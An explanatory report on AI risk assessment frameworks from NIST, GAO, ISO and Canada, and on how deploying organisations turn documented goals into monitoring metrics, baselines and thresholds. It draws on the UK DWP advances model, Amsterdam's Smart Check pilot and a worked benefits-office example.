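# Risk assessment frameworks for deployed AI, and how they set monitoring goals and thresholds

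## How a stated goal becomes a monitoring threshold

An AI risk assessment framework is a set of rules or recommendations for judging what could go wrong when an organisation uses an AI system, and for monitoring the system afterwards. Governments, bank supervisors, medical regulators and standards bodies have written such frameworks. Some are binding law, while others are voluntary, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They differ a great deal in detail, but most call for the organisation to write down what the system is for, measure whether it still serves that purpose, and act when it does not.

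A monitoring threshold is the measured value at which someone must review the system, correct it or shut it down. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on keeping services running through disruption, argues that AI typically fails by getting worse rather than by going offline. A limit on downtime is therefore not enough, and an organisation should have "defined in advance how bad is too bad". Everyone notices an outage, but when a model makes a few more mistakes each month, nobody has a reason to act on any particular day unless a threshold has already been set.

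### The chain from goal to response

Take a government office that pays benefits. It uses an AI tool to pick out claims that staff should check by hand before any money goes out. The office wants to catch fraud, and it does not want to hold up people whose claims are valid. The office is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. Whoever built or supplied the tool is the provider. Between the office's purpose and its response to a problem lie these links:

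| Link | Meaning | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | One AI system put to one purpose, in one setting, for one group of people | Choosing new claims for manual checks before payment |
| Risk assessment | A structured judgement of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be | Fraud slips through; a family with a valid claim waits for rent money |
| Documented goal | A written statement of what the use should achieve and what harm it must stay below | Find more fraud than random checks would; keep valid claims moving |
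| Metric | The quantity that shows whether the use meets a goal | Share of checked claims that prove fraudulent; extra days that valid claimants wait |
| Baseline | The value to compare later values with | Results of random checks; waiting time for unchecked claims |
| Risk tolerance | The amount of risk the organisation has decided to accept in pursuit of a goal | How much extra waiting the office will accept in order to find fraud |
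| Monitoring threshold | The value of the metric at which someone must act | A set fall in fraud found, or a set rise in waiting time |
| Response | The action, and the person who takes it | A manager investigates, has the tool retrained, or returns to random checks |
| Revision | A fresh look at the earlier links when the system or its setting changes | New benefit rules, so new goals and a new baseline |

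Many frameworks combine the early steps from goal to threshold in an impact assessment, a written account of why an AI system is being used, its expected benefits and its likely effects on people. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which the agency is now revising, lists most of the steps separately. The list starts with documented purposes, goals and risk tolerances, followed by metrics, monitoring in production, and a way to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose results no longer fit its intended use. The organisation using the framework sets the threshold value.

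The two goals in the benefits office need two metrics. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), for example, uses two for a model that screens requests for advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first Universal Credit money. For the fraud goal, DWP compares the model with a random control group. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public transparency record from DWP, the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk in 2024/25. For the other goal, DWP measures delay. When the model flags a request and a member of staff then approves it, the median payment arrives one day later than it would with automatic approval.

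Neither figure can replace the other. If half the checking staff left, the queue of flagged claims would grow and valid claimants would wait longer, but the share of flagged claims that proved fraudulent might not change. Even the right metric can miss the harm it is meant to detect. The median wait can be one day while some claimants wait much longer, and the goal exists to protect those who wait longest.

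DWP also tests a third goal, fair treatment. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), its fairness assessment of the same tool, compares how often the model flags each group with how often staff then confirm fraud in that group. Both measures are ratios to a comparison group, and DWP calls a ratio outside 0.80 to 1.25 "notable". The model flagged claimants aged 16 to 34 more often than those aged 35 to 44, and staff also confirmed fraud among them more often, so DWP accepted the difference. The model also flagged some other age groups and non-UK nationals more often, but staff did not confirm fraud among them at a higher rate, and DWP decided to retrain the model.

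So one document covers the process from goal to response, but the numerical band only set how large a difference had to be before it mattered. The decision to retrain rested on the mismatch between the two measures and on judgement. The published trigger for fraud detection itself is even looser, since DWP retrains after "a significant reduction in performance" and gives no figure. An unpublished figure may exist, because the department withholds several technical fields of the record under freedom of information law. The question of when to retrain will come up again, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department is testing a model to select existing claims for review, with staff making all decisions.

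### Four meanings of "threshold"

People who work on AI risk use the word for several different lines, and confusing them causes real trouble.

A framework sorts uses into risk tiers, and a use's tier determines which duties apply. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), for instance, recommends more frequent and more detailed monitoring for systems in higher risk classes. A use can be in the highest tier even when the system performs well.

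A decision cutoff applies to one case at a time. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes Smart Check, a model the city built to screen welfare applications. Smart Check sent every applicant with a risk score above 0.56 for further investigation, but a score above that cutoff had no consequences for the model itself.

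A monitoring threshold works on the whole run of cases. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, give it a compact form. Let M₀ be the model's performance before deployment and M₁ its performance later. Someone has to act when

M₀ − M₁ > τ

where τ (tau) is the largest drop that the user will accept. In medicine, they write, τ should reflect what counts as a clinically meaningful fall. No statistical method can supply it, because it expresses how much harm somebody is willing to tolerate.

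The cutoff and the monitoring threshold affect each other. If the benefits office lowers its cutoff, staff check more claims, find more fraud and delay more people with valid claims, even though the model hasn't changed. If the office moves the cutoff to stop one monitoring alarm, it may well trigger another.

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models, also set capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. These thresholds concern what a model can do rather than how it performs in one use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found them to be mostly qualitative.

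### Why a system that passed its tests can fail later

Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare AI, passed the city's internal tests. The city's written aims were to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The first version wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with Western nationality. After the city changed the weight of past cases in the training data, the gap nearly disappeared. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that internal tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy.

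Then the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in a 2023 pilot. The model flagged more people than the old process and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed further review. The bias also returned, this time in the opposite direction. Lighthouse Reports found that the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. The city stopped the pilot that November.

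The training data partly explains this. More than half of the past cases in it were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cutoff was too low for the real population. That would explain the excess flags but not the reversed bias. Much of this mismatch existed on the first day of the pilot, so "drift" is probably the wrong word for it.

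Drift is a change over time, and it comes in several forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change while their link to the outcome stays the same. For example, a large local employer closes, and the benefits office receives many older, first-time claimants, whom the model has rarely assessed. In label shift, the outcomes change in frequency, as when an organised gang doubles the amount of fraud. Dolin and colleagues give seasonal flu as a medical example. In concept drift, the link between inputs and outcome changes. For example, fraudsters learn which answers lead to a check and stop giving them, so a claim that used to be low-risk no longer is.

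Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* that some data shifts degrade a model's performance and others do not. An alarm that tracks only input drift therefore does not measure whether the model is meeting its performance goal.

Claimants and staff also adapt to the tool. Staff may look harder for faults in a claim if they know the tool flagged it, so DWP mixes random cases in with the flagged ones and doesn't tell staff which are which. Otherwise, the tool could appear to improve simply because staff had begun to trust it.

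Finally, the provider may change the model. If it is a language model running on the provider's own servers, the deployer may not hear about the change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a 2023 measurement in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% in three months, with no change of version number. GPT-4 is long out of date, but providers still alter weights, safety policies and infrastructure without changing the model's address. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model in the compliance documents may therefore not be the one customers are using.

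Many frameworks require a new assessment after a significant change, meaning one large enough to make earlier assessments unreliable, though the wording varies by law. The deployer then replaces the old baseline with a new one, which is called re-baselining. If the new version performs worse and the deployer accepts its performance as the baseline, the alert threshold drops too and no alarm goes off. The new baseline therefore has to meet the documented goal before the deployer adopts it.

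### Late answers and missing answers

All of this is harder to manage because the office often can't quickly see which decisions were wrong. Ground truth, the correct answer or real outcome used to check an output, tends to arrive late. Banks learn about card fraud days or weeks afterwards, when customers complain, and in clinical settings the wait can be years. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) calls this interval the "blind period" and tests what a monitor can detect during it. He took about 590,000 card and online transactions, deliberately introduced drift and withheld the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. Indirect indicators caught the input drift every time but missed concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. A better detector would not have helped, because nothing in the data available to it had changed. Fraudsters create this situation when they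 imitate honest customers.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a monitor that was meant to raise an alarm when precision, the share of flagged cases that were truly positive, fell more than 5% below its baseline. The alarm fired soon after the decline began when outcomes were available immediately, but never fired when they arrived a month late. This is partly because the simulation covered only about 33 days. Still, at the simulated rate of 300 cases a day, the model would have handled some 9,000 cases before the first late outcome came in.

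The benefits office never learns whether some claims were fraudulent, because staff only find out about the claims they check. A fraudulent claim that goes unchecked may continue to be paid. A random control group remedies this by having staff also check claims that the model would have let through. Even then, whether a claim is labeled fraudulent depends on a caseworker's decision, and Amsterdam admitted that its own labels were open to subjective interpretation.

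### The two errors of an alarm

An alarm can go off when nothing is wrong, or stay silent while the system gets worse. Making it less sensitive reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more deterioration.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured the first error by drawing a daily sample from an unchanging set of income records for 30 days, so every alarm was false. One detector was the population stability index, which banks widely use to compare how values are spread across bands. At the usual threshold of 0.2, it raised an alarm on all 30 days with samples of 50 records, on about 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. A small benefits office that copied this threshold from a large bank would get an alarm every day, and its staff would soon ignore the alarms.

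Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, almost never raised a false alarm in the same experiments, but it also almost never detected real drift. Singh also reports that a stricter statistical setting reduced false alarms but led to missed drift. However, the paper's detailed counts show the same number of false alarms with and without that setting, so this result needs checking.

To set an alarm, the office therefore has to choose τ, the size of drop that matters, and how much evidence it needs before concluding that such a drop has happened. The amount of evidence depends on which error does more harm. A false alarm about delays takes up a manager's afternoon, while a missed one leaves people without money for food. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends that organisations write down their tolerance for both errors, and recalibrate their thresholds on a regular schedule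 and after major system changes.

### Who knows the goal, and who has the data

The deployer is the natural choice to set the threshold, because only the benefits office knows how long a claimant can reasonably wait, or how much fraud justifies the delay. But if the office bought the tool, it may not know what data the provider trained it on, how the model works inside, or whether the model changed overnight. The provider knows those things but usually cannot see whether a flagged claimant turned out to be honest.

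*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on workshops and a literature review, describes how this split affects both developers and deployers. Developers often do not know how customers use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and reports it to them. Deployers complained that they could not see what outside suppliers did with their data. Some of the obstacles are legal, since activity logs may contain personal data that nobody can share without consent, and others are commercial.

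DWP avoids most of this because it lists no third party for its advances model. The department built the tool, set the goals and employs the people who check the claims. A deployer that buys its tool has to get the missing information by contract, or produce some of it by testing each update itself, as *Test Before You Deploy* proposes.

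## NIST, GAO and ISO: frameworks that leave the number to the organisation

NIST published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023, after Congress called for such a framework in a 2020 law. NIST describes it as "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". Because the framework has to serve hospitals as well as benefits offices, it cannot set specific limits, such as how many days a claimant may wait. NIST instead lists the decisions an organisation should make and record to set its own limit. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, took much the same approach in 2021, as have the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.

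### From purpose to shutdown in the NIST framework

The framework has four parts, which NIST calls functions. Govern covers the whole organisation, including its policies and who is responsible for what. Map covers what a system is for and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing, and Manage covers the response. NIST divides each function into numbered subcategories, most of them a sentence or two long, and warns that they are not a checklist and need not be followed in order. Some organisations may use only a selection. Still, nine of the subcategories form a fairly clear path from goal to response.

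| Subcategory | What NIST wants in place | What the organisation still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| MAP 1.1 | A record of the intended purpose, the setting, the users, the likely good and bad effects, and related metrics | Which effects matter most |
| MAP 1.3 | A record of the organisation's mission and its goals for AI | How ambitious the goals are |
| MAP 1.5 | A record of its risk tolerances | How much harm to accept |
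| MEASURE 1.1 | Metrics for the mapped risks, starting with the most significant, and a note of any risk that nobody will or can measure | Which risks come first |
| MEASURE 2.4 | Monitoring of the system's functions and behaviour in production | How often, and on how many cases |
| MEASURE 3.1 | People and methods to track known and new risks, using factors such as intended and actual performance | How far the two may diverge |
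| MANAGE 1.1 | A decision on whether the system achieves its purpose and should go ahead | What counts as achieving it |
| MANAGE 2.4 | A way to replace or switch off a system whose results do not fit its intended use, and people responsible for doing so | When the results stop fitting |
| MANAGE 4.1 | A working monitoring plan, with user feedback, appeals, incident response and change management | What sets each part in motion |

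Suppose the benefits office follows this path for its second goal, keeping valid claims moving. Under MAP 1.1, it writes that the tool picks new claims for manual checks and that some people with valid claims will wait longer as a result. Under MAP 1.3, it connects this to its wider aim of paying people on time. Under MAP 1.5, it has to say how much extra waiting it will accept, and it chooses a median of two days.

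The later steps depend on the two-day tolerance the office set under MAP 1.5. Under MEASURE 1.1, the office chooses a metric, the extra days that valid claimants wait, and under MEASURE 2.4 it measures this every month. Under MEASURE 3.1, it compares the results with what it intended. Without the tolerance, it could not tell whether a median of three days was acceptable. The tolerance also lets the office judge a pilot under MANAGE 1.1, and tells the person it appointed under MANAGE 2.4 when to consider switching the tool off. Under MANAGE 4.1, the office continues this process and also considers complaints and appeals, which may show that a few people are waiting for weeks even though the median is acceptable.

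None of the nine subcategories contains a number. The office chose two days, but twenty would have fitted the framework equally well. The Core compares a system with a tolerance most directly in MEASURE 2.6, on safety, where NIST asks for evidence that the remaining risk of a system about to be deployed does not exceed the organisation's tolerance. For a system already in use, the clearest guidance is in the Playbook, NIST's companion collection of suggested actions.

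The Playbook's chapter on *Manage*, the last of NIST's functions, lists situations in which an organisation may need to bypass or deactivate a system. These include finding risks that "exceed tolerance thresholds", the system reaching the end of its life, and the organisation lacking the capacity to fix a problem. NIST also suggests having a backup ready, because switching off a tool that is in use can itself do harm. The benefits office can already fall back on random checks. After a shutdown, the office should look for the root cause, keep the evidence for any legal review, and set criteria that an updated tool must meet before it returns.

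Elsewhere in the chapter, NIST recommends decommissioning systems that exceed risk tolerances and recalibrating those tolerances, as needed, in light of what monitoring finds. Each recommendation is sensible on its own, since an office may well learn from monitoring that its first guess was unrealistic. Together, though, they let the office either decommission the tool when the median wait reaches three days or decide that three days is tolerable. Raising the tolerance, like accepting a worse baseline after an update, stops the alert without shortening the wait for claimants. NIST does suggest documenting decisions about risk tolerance, so an outsider with access to the file could at least see that the office raised its tolerance after exceeding it.

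### A revision that has little to do with thresholds

NIST is revising the framework after the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST (2026) listed the task in a March update on its AI work but had not published a revised version by early December 2026. It will update the Playbook only after the framework.

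None of the nine subcategories in the table mentions those subjects, so the path from goal to response may well stay the same. GOVERN 3 seems more likely to be edited, because it covers diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce. The outcome for MEASURE 2.11, under which organisations evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, is harder to predict. It uses none of the terms in the White House's instruction but covers a closely related subject. A change there would matter for monitoring, because comparisons between groups, like the ones that led DWP to retrain its advances model, can reveal a problem that an overall average hides.

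Meanwhile, NIST has been supplementing the old text. It published a profile for generative AI in 2024, and its *AI Risk Management Framework* page announces an April 2026 concept note for another profile, for operators of critical infrastructure. In August it released a draft method for evaluating AI systems and took comments until 6 October. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft gives organisations a four-stage process for building their own assessments in place of "one-size-fits-all tests". As in 2023, NIST leaves the objectives to the organisation.

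An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", although Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that legal definitions stay the same for now. NIST's 2017 topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

### A range of drift and a measurable objective

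GAO wrote its accountability framework, GAO-21-519SP, after a forum with experts from government, industry and nonprofit groups. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) organises it around four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring. Under governance, GAO wants users of AI to set clear goals. According to a summary in the trade publication HSToday, the monitoring principle means that organisations should plan continuous or routine monitoring, establish the range of data and model drift consistent with the results they want, and document what they find.

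GAO is more specific here than NIST, because the range of drift it asks for is difficult to express without numbers. An organisation could follow all nine NIST subcategories with a tolerance written entirely in words, like DWP's published trigger for retraining. Because GAO audits agencies, a documented range also gives an auditor something to compare with the monitoring results.

A range can have an upper limit as well as a lower one, so that rises also trigger an alarm. If the share of flagged claims that staff confirm as fraudulent jumps from 30% to 45% in a month, the tool may have improved, or caseworkers may have started to assume that whatever it flags is fraudulent.

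Drift is still an indirect measure of a goal, because the inputs and the performance can change independently. GAO rightly ties the range to desired results, but the office has to establish that link itself. It would need past data showing how many missed frauds or how much extra waiting accompanied different amounts of drift, and a new tool may have no such data.

GAO also asks organisations to identify the conditions under which they may expand a system beyond its current use. This helps to stop them from applying a threshold to a use it doesn't suit. For example, the limit that the office chose for new claims is a poor guide to the limit for existing ones, because a person wrongly flagged there may already depend on the money.

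ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets requirements for an AI management system, which means the policies, roles and procedures through which a whole organisation runs its AI work. The organisation must set objectives for AI, make them measurable where practicable, monitor them and update them as appropriate. It must also decide what to measure, how and when. Outside bodies can certify an organisation against this standard, but not against NIST's framework.

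"Where practicable" leaves some room, as an office might argue that it cannot practicably measure hardship. Even a measurable objective can be weak. An office could set the maximum extra wait for valid claimants at two days or at thirty, and both objectives would be equally measurable. Certification can show whether the office has an objective and follows its own procedures, but not which limit it chose.

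ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on impact assessments. It covers thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, but these are closer to risk tiers than to monitoring thresholds. They help an organisation decide which proposed uses need closer scrutiny and which to limit or rule out. A benefits office might class its fraud tool as a sensitive use because a mistake can leave someone without rent money. The office would then assess the tool more fully, but it would still have to decide how many mistakes per month should stop the tool.

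An ISO standard also may not match the law. In their report for NIST, Rao and colleagues cite an analysis that found that ISO standards and the EU AI Act differ on what counts as an AI system. The Act has its own European standards.

### What practitioners told NIST

Thresholds were still not routine after three years of the AI RMF. The evidence comes from the same report, NIST AI 800-4 (March 2026), by Rao and colleagues at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for federal staff, a small one for outside experts, and a large one with 157 people. The attendance figures for each workshop add up to 216, but an appendix gives a total of more than 250.

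The team also reviewed 87 papers, starting from 23 and following citations. Two reviewers then sorted the statements from the workshops by theme. For a first draft of the themes, they combined their own scheme with suggestions from three language models, and workshop participants later criticised and amended the result. It has six categories of monitoring:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
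- operations, or whether the service stays consistent
- human factors, which concerns how people and the system interact
- security against attack and misuse
- compliance with laws and other rules
- large-scale impacts on people and society

The benefits office's first metric, the share of checked claims that prove fraudulent, clearly belongs under functionality. Its second, how long claimants wait, is harder to place. Claimants who wait longer may never interact with the tool, and one extra day is hardly a large-scale impact, though it could be if it happened to everybody. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, but an office that sorted its metrics by the six categories might put most of its effort into the tool and leave the waiting to someone else.

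Under functionality, the report lists "establishing performance baselines and thresholds" as a gap, meaning an area that has had too little attention. One participant asked, "Were performance baselines established?" Others also wanted "deviation thresholds", so that a large enough departure from the baseline would trigger a review or correction. Another said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly.

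This is evidence of what informed people find difficult. It can't show how common the problem is, because the center invited the participants to the smaller workshops, worked from notes rather than recordings, and did not survey what organisations do. The report describes the gap but offers no method for choosing a deviation threshold.

Part of the difficulty is that metrics depend on the use. Participants complained that each use case had its own logic for generating metrics, which made it hard to build common monitoring tools. Rao and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a system may be valuable even if it works only for some inputs. The benefits tool, for example, might be excellent on claims from employees and useless on claims from the self-employed. Its overall accuracy would look mediocre, but if the office used it only for employees' claims, it would be a good tool, and the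 metric should cover only those claims.

When the office has its metric and its limit, people start to work towards them. Participants raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. Take 10,000 claims, of which 500 are fraudulent. The tool flags 1,000 claims and 300 of them prove fraudulent, a share of 30%. Now a manager, worried that the share will fall below the threshold, raises the decision cutoff so that the tool flags only the 400 most suspicious claims. Of these, 200 prove fraudulent:

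300 / 1,000 = 30%

200 / 400 = 50%

The metric has improved by two-thirds, but the office now misses 300 fraudulent claims, up from 200. This can happen without anyone cheating, since the manager may sincerely believe that a higher hit rate means a better tool. Also tracking the total fraud found would expose the problem, as would regular random checks of claims the tool let through. NIST's MEASURE 1.2 provides a more general safeguard by having organisations regularly reassess whether their metrics are still appropriate.

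Participants also worried about the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where the data are. The office's computers record every payment date, so the office can measure delay to the day, but it has no record of a claimant who borrowed money at high interest while waiting. MEASURE 1.1 is useful here because it also tells organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure. The office could write "we do not know what people do while they wait" in the file, which would at least stop managers from treating the median delay as the whole harm.

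Ground truth may also be missing. A fraud check eventually produces some kind of answer for the claims that staff examine, though tracking outcomes that arrive late costs money. If the office also uses a language model to write letters explaining its decisions, there may be no collection of correct letters to compare them with. Rao and colleagues cite research warning that evaluators then often have no reliable way to decide whether an output is right. A threshold on the share of correct letters means very little until someone has defined a correct letter and paid people to check a sample.

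The concerns that Rao and colleagues collected about functionality were mostly about how to measure it, while those about compliance were mostly about what to measure. This seems plausible, since frameworks call for organisations to monitor without specifying the quantity.

### Who should choose the number?

The frameworks leave the number to the organisation because the same change in a metric has different consequences in different settings. A five-point fall in precision wastes some staff time at the benefits office, while in a cancer clinic it could mean unnecessary biopsies. A single limit strict enough for the clinic would have the office investigating constantly. A threshold that works in one setting can also fail in another for purely statistical reasons, as Singh's false alarms on small samples showed. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's announcement of AI 800-4, includes among its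 open questions whether monitoring should vary with the level of risk or the particular use.

This is a good argument against setting one number for everybody, but it gives less support for letting each deployer choose its own. The organisation picks the metric, sets the tolerance, collects the data and decides whether a result is bad enough to act on. It therefore assesses its own performance, and a lenient assessment usually saves it money or embarrassment. The claimants waiting for rent money bear the risk that the office has decided to tolerate, and the framework gives them no say in that decision.

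Participants in the NIST workshops shared this concern. One asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" Others mentioned weak incentives to worry about harm to people, and developers who move fast even where mistakes have serious consequences. Even a well-meaning organisation can set a poor threshold if it lacks qualified staff. One participant expected such organisations to have "blind spots and overconfidence".

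Amsterdam is a useful counterexample, since the city stopped Smart Check for failing aims it had written itself, without needing a number from outside. But Smart Check was still a pilot, so stopping was relatively easy. It would be harder for an office that has run a tool for five years and let half its checking staff go.

A written goal does restrict the choice somewhat. Go back to the office whose tool finds fraud in 30% of the claims it flags, while random checks find it in 5%. In the notation of Dolin and colleagues, M₀ is 0.30 and the office acts when M₀ − M₁ > τ. With τ at 0.05, it acts once the share drops below 25%. With τ at 0.25, it does nothing until the share drops below 5%, by which point the tool is worse than picking claims at random. The office's documented goal was to find more fraud than random checks would, so τ has to satisfy

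τ < M₀ − R = 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25

where R is the share that random checks find. Anyone who can read the file can make this calculation and object to a threshold that contradicts the goal. It is only an upper limit, though, and a generous one. For the other goal, "keep valid claims moving", no such calculation is possible, because those words are compatible with almost any delay. How precisely an organisation writes its goals therefore determines how far outsiders can check its threshold.

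NIST recommends independent review as a check on organisations assessing themselves, and says it can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest. MEASURE 1.3 calls for regular assessments involving "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers", independent assessors, or both. An organisation can satisfy this using only its own employees. NIST also wants it to consult users and affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". This condition is circular, because an office that tolerates a lot of risk to claimants can use that tolerance to justify not consulting them about it.

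GAO's audits and ISO certification have the advantage of bringing in outside reviewers. An auditor can find that the office never set a range, or that it crossed its limit in March and did nothing until June. The auditor would find it much harder to show that two days was the wrong limit, because neither GAO nor ISO specifies a right one. External review therefore mainly tests whether an organisation keeps its own commitments, which is still useful if they are specific enough for an auditor to identify a breach.

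It seems reasonable, then, for a general framework to leave the threshold value to the organisation. NIST's approach is weaker in letting an organisation go through the whole framework without fixing any value in advance. NIST could ask every deployer to record a metric, a limit, a date and a named person before launch, and to give reasons whenever it moves the limit, without prescribing what the limit should be. The objection about different contexts would not apply, because a hospital and a benefits office can both record a limit.

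The Playbook tells organisations to follow any limit that an outside body has already set. The four-fifths rule for hiring is a well-known US example. Where no such rule exists, NIST suggests that organisations develop their own plans based on accepted risk management practice, so the benefits office would still have to decide for itself how long people can wait.

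## Canada and Australia: questionnaires that set the level of oversight

NIST leaves each organisation to decide how closely to oversee an AI system. Canada's federal government makes part of that decision for its departments, before a new system handles any real cases. At that stage nobody knows the system's error rate, but the department does know whether an error would delay a fishing licence or leave someone without disability benefits, and how easily that person could get the decision reversed. A questionnaire converts this knowledge into a score, which places the system in one of four risk tiers, called impact levels. Australia's government also assesses systems in advance, but it rates each kind of risk separately.

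### How a Canadian department scores a system

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in 2019, and the government last amended it in June 2025. It covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the tax agency. It covers even simple rule-based software that assists or replaces human judgment, as well as pilots that affect real people. In Canada, both the benefits office's fraud tool and a trial like Amsterdam's would therefore need an assessment.

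The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to manage the risk. The department completes it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publishes the final results. Each answer can carry points. Using personal data, for example, adds points. Treasury Board staff decide how many points an answer carries by judging how important the question is relative to the others, as Kaye (2024) reports in *AI Governance on the Ground*.

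The risk points add up to the raw impact score. The last column below gives invented scores for the benefits office.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 14 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 24 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The mitigation points add up separately, to a maximum of 77, and matter only if they reach 80% of that maximum. Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department needs 62 points. It may then deduct 15% from its raw impact score:

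current score = raw score, if the mitigation score is below 61.6

current score = 0.85 × raw score, if the mitigation score is 61.6 or more

The current score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. The ranges are in whole percentages, which leaves small gaps between them. For instance, a score of 43 is 25.4%, which falls in one of these gaps, and the tool's documentation gives no rounding rule.

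The duties in the next table come from the 2023 text of the Directive. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft for the 2025 amendments, left them unchanged except where the table shows a difference.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Little to none | Moderate | High | Very high |
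| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human decides | A human decides |
| Approval to operate | None in 2023; assistant deputy minister in the draft | None in 2023; assistant deputy minister in the draft | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

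### How mitigation moves a system down a level

With 90 points, the benefits office is at 90 / 169 = 53%, which is Level III. Suppose its mitigation score is 58. That is 75% of the maximum, so it gets no reduction. The office then consults groups that represent claimants, sets up an audit trail and improves its appeals process. In a new assessment, its mitigation score rises to 64, or 83% of the maximum:

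0.85 × 90 = 76.5

76.5 / 169 = 45%

The tool is now at Level II. It still needs one peer reviewer, but a human no longer has to make the final decision, and the department's top official no longer has to approve the launch. The idea is reasonable, because good records and a quick appeal make a mistake less harmful. Still, it is odd that an office can be allowed to remove a person from the decision by keeping better records, since a claimant wrongly refused money might want both a human decision and a good appeal process.

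Under the 80% rule, a single mitigation point moves the office from Level III (at 61 points) to Level II (at 62), although one extra point can hardly change the danger to claimants that much. The deduction can move a system from Level II to Level I only if its raw score is at most about 29%, from III to II only up to about 59%, and from IV to III only up to about 88%. Above these limits, even perfect mitigation doesn't change the system's level.

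### Monitoring at every level

The impact level has less effect on monitoring than on human involvement. Departments must develop processes to monitor outcomes "on a scheduled basis" for systems at every level, but they choose the schedule. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests that a department might review its assessment more often if the system is at Level III or IV, handles a high volume of cases, affects many people or operates in a fast-changing environment. A Level I system that handles many cases might therefore warrant more frequent reviews than a Level III system that handles few.

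The questionnaire collects some of the information needed to set a monitoring threshold. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) requires a department to give its current performance targets, its performance against them, and how it expects the system to change that performance. The benefits office might write that it aims to pay 90% of valid claims within five days, now pays 84% on time, and expects to reach 88% with the tool. It would then have a goal, a baseline and a prediction to check against later results. The Directive also requires departments to publish information on how effectively a system meets programme objectives, so outsiders could in principle make the comparison. But the Directive has no rule for how far results may fall below the prediction before somebody has to act.

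Ashley Casovan, who worked on the Directive, described this gap in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, available on openparliament.ca. Casovan recalled that people looked for "the acceptable standards or the bar that they'd need to meet", but nobody had developed one. So Canada's questionnaire can determine who must review and approve a tool without defining the standard it must meet.

The 2024 draft came closer to a response rule. It would have departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases in which staff overrode the system, then use these records to find and correct problems. Overrides are a promising metric because departments can count them long before they know the final outcome of a fraud case. But a fall in overrides, like a jump in confirmed fraud, may only mean that staff have come to trust the tool.

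When a department buys a system from a company, the Directive uses contract terms to address part of the information problem. Under the 2023 text, the department must receive and keep every released version of proprietary software components, and the government must keep the right to test them for purposes such as an audit or investigation. The benefits office could then run the same claims through two versions to see what an update had changed. This would be much harder with a language model that runs on the provider's servers, because the department may never receive a copy.

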